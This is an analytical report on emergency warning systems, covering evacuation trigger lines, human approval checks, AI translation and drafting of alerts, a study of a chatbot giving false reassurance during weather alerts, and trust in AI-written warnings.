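Suppose a fire moves at 2 kilometers an hour, residents need two hours to get out, and the order takes 30 minutes to reach them. The trigger line should be 5 kilometers away. If the order took five minutes, the line could be about 4.2 kilometers away, and fewer people would have to leave for fires that never arrive. If wind drove the fire at 6 kilometers an hour and the order still took 30 minutes, the line would have to be 15 kilometers away. If a fire starts inside the line, the order should go out immediately.

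A trigger line might have helped in Altadena. If the plan had said that fire in the foothills above Lake Avenue meant evacuating the western zones, the crew's radio report at 2:18 a.m. would have been enough for commanders to request the orders. They requested them 42 minutes later, and the emergency office took another 25 minutes to send them, at 3:25. If commanders had made the request at 2:18 and sending had still taken 25 minutes, the orders would have gone out at 2:43. If someone at the command post could have sent them within five minutes, they would have gone out by 2:23, about an hour earlier than they did.

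But a trigger line only works if someone sees the fire cross it. Wind had grounded the aircraft, it was dark and smoky, and embers can land well beyond the line. The county fire department now uses FireGuard, a National Guard satellite program, and is testing a service from OroraTech that applies AI to data from more than 25 satellites. These tools would have addressed the commanders' difficulty seeing the fire more directly than faster messaging would have.

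### Who decides, and what is automatic

Software does little of the deciding in Los Angeles:

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Locating the fire | Crews, cameras, aircraft and satellites |
| Choosing which zones to evacuate | Fire department commanders |
| Passing the request on | People, by radio, phone or text message |
| Preparing and sending the alert | Emergency office staff, using templates and mapped zones |
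| Delivering it to phones | Automatic |

The county code gives the emergency office authority to issue public alerts, according to the county's chief executive, Joseph Nicchitta, in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (2025). McChrystal Group asked the county to make clear that the fire department chooses which zones to evacuate, the sheriff's department carries out the evacuation and the emergency office handles the messages. It also asked the county to remind crews and deputies that they can start evacuating people on their own authority if they tell the command post. The plan that sets this out was still a draft in August 2026, 19 months after the fires, according to Nicchitta's *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (2026).

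A simulation or a trigger line has no legal force in this arrangement. It can help a commander decide faster or in advance, but the commander still has to request the order.

The clearest figures on time saved are for the next step, turning a decision into a public alert. The Associated Press reports that this took 20 to 30 minutes in January 2025, compared with 30 to 60 under the old system. A member of the emergency office at the command post phoned or texted a colleague at the operations center, who entered the zones and sent the alert. A commentary in Government Technology puts the delay at 30 minutes or more for every alert. Genasys credits its software with "dramatic improvements" in speed. The review's ranges suggest a saving of about 20 minutes, but part of that may have other causes, because the ranges come from different emergencies with different staff.

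Much of the remaining delay comes from passing the request between people. McChrystal Group recommended cutting unnecessary handoffs and letting the staff member at the command post update the zones directly. Nicchitta describes monthly alert drills and an evacuation drill in Topanga in April 2026, but gives no times for either. Timing each step in those drills would be an easy way to measure how much time the changes have saved. The office had 37 positions during the fires, and its 2026–27 budget adds 44.

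### When a second person helps

A second person catches an error only by knowing or noticing something that the first did not. Hawaii is a good case for a two-person rule, because the other warning officers had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. One of them would almost certainly have stopped the alert if the software had required a second officer to confirm it.

The rule is much weaker when the same thing misleads both people. Suppose an officer mistakenly tries to send a live alert in one drill out of 1,000, and a colleague who judges independently misses the mistake one time in 20. The public then gets a false alert in one drill out of 20,000. Now suppose that in a fifth of the first officer's mistakes, the drill misleads both officers, perhaps because the recording leaves out the word "exercise". The rate rises to about one in 4,200, and these shared mistakes cause five out of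 six false alerts. A better script would therefore reduce false alerts far more than training the second officer to be more careful.

A phone call back to Pacific Command would have been a more independent check. Pacific Command already knew there was no missile when the agency's director contacted it at 8:10. But the call would have taken a minute or two, which is a long delay if the missile is real.

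In the Kenneth Fire, a second person would have seen the same screen as the first, with the correct area marked, and approved the message, because the error arose later. A useful check would compare the area the operator chose with the area the alert is about to cover, which software can do instantly.

The FCC recommended a second person's approval only for alerts that affect a large share of the population, which keeps the rule from slowing ordinary evacuations. The county issued 158 evacuation notices for the Eaton Fire alone, and with four trained people, a second approval for each would have added delay on a night when orders were already late. But the limit has to be based on the area the software will actually alert. The Kenneth Fire message was meant for a small area, so a limit based on the intended area would have exempted it.

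A strict rule also prevents any alert from going out if the second person cannot be reached. Hawaii's day supervisor was in the wrong place when the drill began, and Kerr County's officials were asleep when the river rose. Letting any qualified colleague approve an alert reduces this risk. If each of two colleagues is away from the desk a tenth of the time, and their absences are unrelated, both are away only 1% of the time. But a shift change or a fire alarm in the building could take both away at once. The state warning center could then serve as the backup, since it can send alerts in all 58 California counties.

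A short countdown would be another way to include the second person. When an officer pressed send, the software could sound an alarm in the room and release the alert after 60 seconds unless a colleague stopped it. If nobody else was there, the alert would still go out, a minute late. In Hawaii, the other officers first learned that the alert was live when the sender's phone went off. With a countdown, they would have known a minute earlier, while they could still stop it.

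## Warnings drafted by language models

After the false missile alert in Hawaii, an official took 14 minutes to write and send a correction. A language model can draft or translate a warning in about a minute, but the official who approves it has to check the wording as well as the danger.

### Translating the weather

The US National Weather Service began using AI to translate its forecasts, watches and warnings in 2021. *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, lists five languages: Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. The National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of the service's forecast offices were taking part in December 2025. The center has officially issued AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 season.

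Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Bilingual*, describe how the service and the company LILT developed the system with bilingual forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The model drafted a translation and a forecaster corrected it. The system stored each approved sentence and reused it whenever the same English sentence came up again, so forecasters could concentrate on the new ones. They soon worked much faster:

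| Product | By hand | With AI, 2022 | With AI, 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tropical Weather Outlook | 10–30 min | 2–5 min | 2–3 min |
| Public hurricane advisory | 45–60 min | 10–15 min | 5–7 min |

Hurricane advisories repeat many of their sentences, so the saving is probably smaller for an unusual event. In the pilot, forecasters had an hour to edit or stop each translation before the system sent it automatically. That delay is acceptable for a hurricane that is days away, but a tornado warning would have expired by then.

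For urgent warnings, the service can skip human review of the translation. In the workflow that Bozeman (2024) presented, a script sends the English text to the model as soon as an office releases it, adds a legal disclaimer, posts the translation on a website and emails it to local contacts. Nobody approves the translation, although a forecaster has approved the English text. The process takes about a minute, according to MeriTalk, so part of the time saved comes from removing the reviewer.

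These translations have a limited audience so far. MeriTalk reports that people have to find a separate website and work through several menus to reach them. The service sends its phone alerts in English and Spanish, but GAO found that state and local authorities, whose alerts may contain evacuation orders, sent most of theirs in English only between December 2019 and December 2024. From 2028, US carriers must support template alerts in English and 14 other languages. Translators can check a template long before a disaster, so authorities don't have to choose between a slow review and none.

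### Drafting in English

Most agencies forbid using AI to write the original warning. Bittle reports that hundreds of companies market AI tools to emergency managers, and that public communication is among the uses that most interest both the companies and the managers. Officials writing under pressure often use jargon and leave out information.

*Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, describes an imaginary county's alert about an ammonia leak. The alert tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning that people in the danger zone should stay indoors. A language model could easily turn this into plain English.

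Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with Emergency Alerts and Warnings* describes a drafting tool that researchers set up. The tool followed instructions on what a warning should contain, kept phone alerts to the limit of 90 or 360 characters, and checked whether the user had left out information. Training data for such tools is also becoming available. *CrisiText* (Gonella, 2025) pairs each warning with three weaker versions so that a model can learn from the contrast.

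Officials can get some of this help without a language model. In 2021, FEMA hired the warning researcher Jeannette Sutton's team to build the Message Design Dashboard, which takes the writer through a series of prompts, according to *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). A fair test of AI drafting would compare it with the dashboard and include the time officials spend checking the draft. The San Juan figures can't be used for this comparison because a translator starts with a finished English text.

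### What an approving official can catch

Sutton (2025), in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, testified to Congress that a warning needs five things: its source, the hazard, the location, the time and guidance on what to do. An official can use this list to check a draft against the incident report. In the ammonia example, the danger zone is north of a highway and people must not try to leave. If the model wrote "south" or told people to evacuate, a dispatcher with a map would have a good chance of noticing.

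The official is more likely to notice an error if the screen shows the facts beside the draft. A fluent draft can cause automation bias, and the mammogram experiments suggest that the official could reduce it by noting the place, time and instruction before reading the draft. Software could also compare the place names and numbers in the draft with those in the facts.

None of this helps much when the official can't read the warning's language. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one of every 100 translations, independently in each of five languages. About 4.9% of warnings would have a serious error in at least one language. An official who reads only Spanish and catches 90% of the Spanish errors would reduce that share to about 4.0%.

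Omissions are especially hard to notice because the remaining text may still read smoothly. The weather service warns in a disclaimer that translations may contain omissions and errors and that the English text is always the authorized version. This disclaimer protects the agency more than it protects readers who rely on the translation because they can't use the English text.

Even a bilingual reviewer may approve a word that many readers don't know. San Juan's forecasters used "tronada" for a thunderstorm, but bilingual Cuban and Mexican staff didn't recognize the word when the developers asked them about it. The national model now uses "tormenta" or "tormenta eléctrica". A correct translation may also sound less urgent than the original. In *Mas Allá de las Palabras*, a dissertation on Spanish hurricane messages, Gaviria Pabon argues that researchers need to test whether AI translations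 communicate risk and lead people to respond appropriately.

The published accuracy scores don't settle these questions. Yoksoulian (2026), in *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*, quotes scores above 95%. The San Juan scores, which reached 99% in 2023, measure how closely the model's word predictions matched the forecasters' edits. A translation with a high score could still get a critical word wrong, such as "not". LILT doesn't calculate this score for the automatic translations, which no person checks.

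The weather service uses back-translation instead. A separate model, without the weather training, translates the message back into English, and staff or software compare the result with the original. A reviewer who knows only English can then spot a missing sentence or a changed instruction. Using a different model also makes it less likely that the back-translation will reverse a mistake and hide it.

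However, back-translation also raises false alarms. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give the example of the title "Tropical Weather Outlook". The Spanish version matched the human translation exactly but came back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics". The French version differed from the human translation and came back as "Tropical weather forecast", yet it did better on four of the five automatic scores. The researchers chose a very short phrase to illustrate how the scores behave, and longer texts should give more sensible results. Still, an agency that held back every low-scoring translation would delay some good ones.

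Some errors enter a warning after it has been approved. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the hurricane center posted a correct Spanish message on Facebook, but Facebook's software translated the Spanish term for storm surge as "cyclonic dizziness" for English speakers. Reviewers at the hurricane center could not have caught this error before the message was released.

Keeping the model accurate also costs money. Bilingual staff and LILT's linguists correct a selection of translations each month to keep it up to date. Smart Cities Dive reports that after the contract lapsed in 2025, the weather service cut the contract's annual value from about $1 million to $600,000, which left the agency with "limited ability" to update the system.

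### Chatbots with no operator

A chatbot that advises the public directly has no official to catch its mistakes, and its users may be unable to tell whether it has checked for warnings. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) begins with a case from Tucson, Arizona, in which a language model without access to official alerts said there were none during a flash flood warning.

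To find out how common this is, Fadurudeen recorded National Weather Service alerts over four days in October 2026 and built 117 replayable cases, covering 69 places with an active alert, 32 American places without one and 16 places abroad. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then advised an imaginary user in each place. In the results below, a neutral prompt leaves out the instructions Fadurudeen wrote for the finished product.

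| Setup | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm where there was no alert | Moderate or stronger alarm where there was no alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alerts and full product prompt | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

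In every case of false reassurance, the model described calm conditions or no immediate threat, and did not flatly deny that an alert existed. A model given only the current weather can easily make this mistake, because many alerts concern weather that hasn't arrived yet. Telling the model to say that it had no access to alerts did not help. It said so in only 12 of 69 answers, and the difference between 26 and 31 could be chance.

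Access to the alerts removed the false reassurance, but with the neutral prompt the model still raised some alarm in 87.5% of the places without an alert, though almost all of these alarms were "minor". If a town has an alert on one day in 20 (an invented figure), at least 94% of the days on which such a chatbot raised an alarm would have no alert. Adding one sentence telling the model to state plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency cut the share of places with false alarms from 87.5% to 31%.

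The zeros for false reassurance call for some caution. Fadurudeen built the product and alone rated its answers. A first pass counted 6 of the full product's 66 answers as false reassurance. Fadurudeen then wrote more detailed categories, and none of the six counted under them. Each had named the alert, though some played it down. That distinction is reasonable, but a user who hears a warning played down may also stay put. The sample also had no alerts of the highest severity, and it probably missed many short ones, such as tornado warnings, because the recording computer was asleep 77% of the time.

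An earlier version of the dataset included ten tsunami warnings, all of which were tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because the model identified one of them as a test. The weather service marks such messages "Test", but the product didn't check for that label, so it could have presented a drill to a user as a real tsunami.

### Climate RADAR: when to ask a person

An agency could also let software handle routine messages and send only the difficult ones to an official. Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, describes a system of this kind called Climate RADAR. It first calculates a risk index for each region and time:

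R = αH + βE + γV + δS

H stands for the hazard, E for how many people and things it could affect, V for their vulnerability and S for social and behavioral signals. A statistical model sets the four weights. A language model then writes advice for residents, volunteers or city staff, and software checks the advice against the index and a set of rules.

The system acts alone only if it passes three tests. Its uncertainty must be below a set limit, the potential harm (the number of people exposed multiplied by the severity of the hazard) must be below a second limit, and the action must fit within a "safety budget". One budget limits the first notification to 20% of the people at risk for two minutes. If the system fails any test, an operator receives the case along with the data sources, the model version and the uncertainty. Citywide sirens and shelter openings always need an operator's approval.

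The rule keeps people in charge of the most consequential messages, but in a severe emergency like the Kerr County flood, many cases would exceed the harm limit at once and wait for an overloaded dispatcher. The uncertainty test also catches errors only when the system's estimated uncertainty is high. Japan's first magnitude estimate in March 2011 was badly wrong, yet it fell within the range that the agency expected. The 20% limit suits an app, which can notify people in stages, better than it suits cell broadcast.

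Lim tested the system on flash floods and heatwaves, using computer replays of past events, a study with 52 participants and a pilot in one city. These are the main results for people:

| Measure | Comparison | Climate RADAR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Took the recommended action | 41.9% | 79.4% |
| Response time | 20.3 min | 11.7 min |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 58.7 | 41.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.38 | 4.41 |

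The first row combines the controlled study with the pilot, so it doesn't show how many people would act in a real emergency. Lim doesn't report the pilot's size or dates. The replays tested how the software handled late or missing data, so they don't show how residents behave.

The comparison message may also have been too weak. In a simulation Lim describes, 42% of participants acted within 20 minutes of a message like "Flood risk in your area", which lacks most of what Sutton recommends, including any advice on what to do. A carefully written human alert might have closed much of the gap. Lim also planned to record how often cases went to an operator, but reports no figures for this or for how many bad messages operators stopped.

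### Do people trust a warning written by AI?

University of Texas researchers found that people often considered AI-generated messages more credible than human-written ones, according to Texas Connect (2025). But the human-written messages made people feel safer, and one of the researchers thought this might make them less motivated to prepare.

Telling people that AI wrote something usually lowers their trust. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study with 261 participants, found that disclosure generally made writing seem less trustworthy and less competent, but less so when the human effort remained visible. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes similar results for news. In one experiment, readers had less trust in articles labeled as AI-generated, even though they rated them accurate and fair. In another, the researchers thought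 readers took the label to mean that no person had supervised the text.

These studies concern ordinary writing and news. In an emergency, people may care less about who wrote a warning, but they may also have more reason to be suspicious. During the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views before fact-checkers could respond, according to Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*.

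If readers mainly object to the lack of supervision, an agency could lose less trust by naming the official who checked the message. The San Juan forecasters could have signed the translations they edited. The weather service could not truthfully add such a label to its urgent translations, because they go out unchecked.
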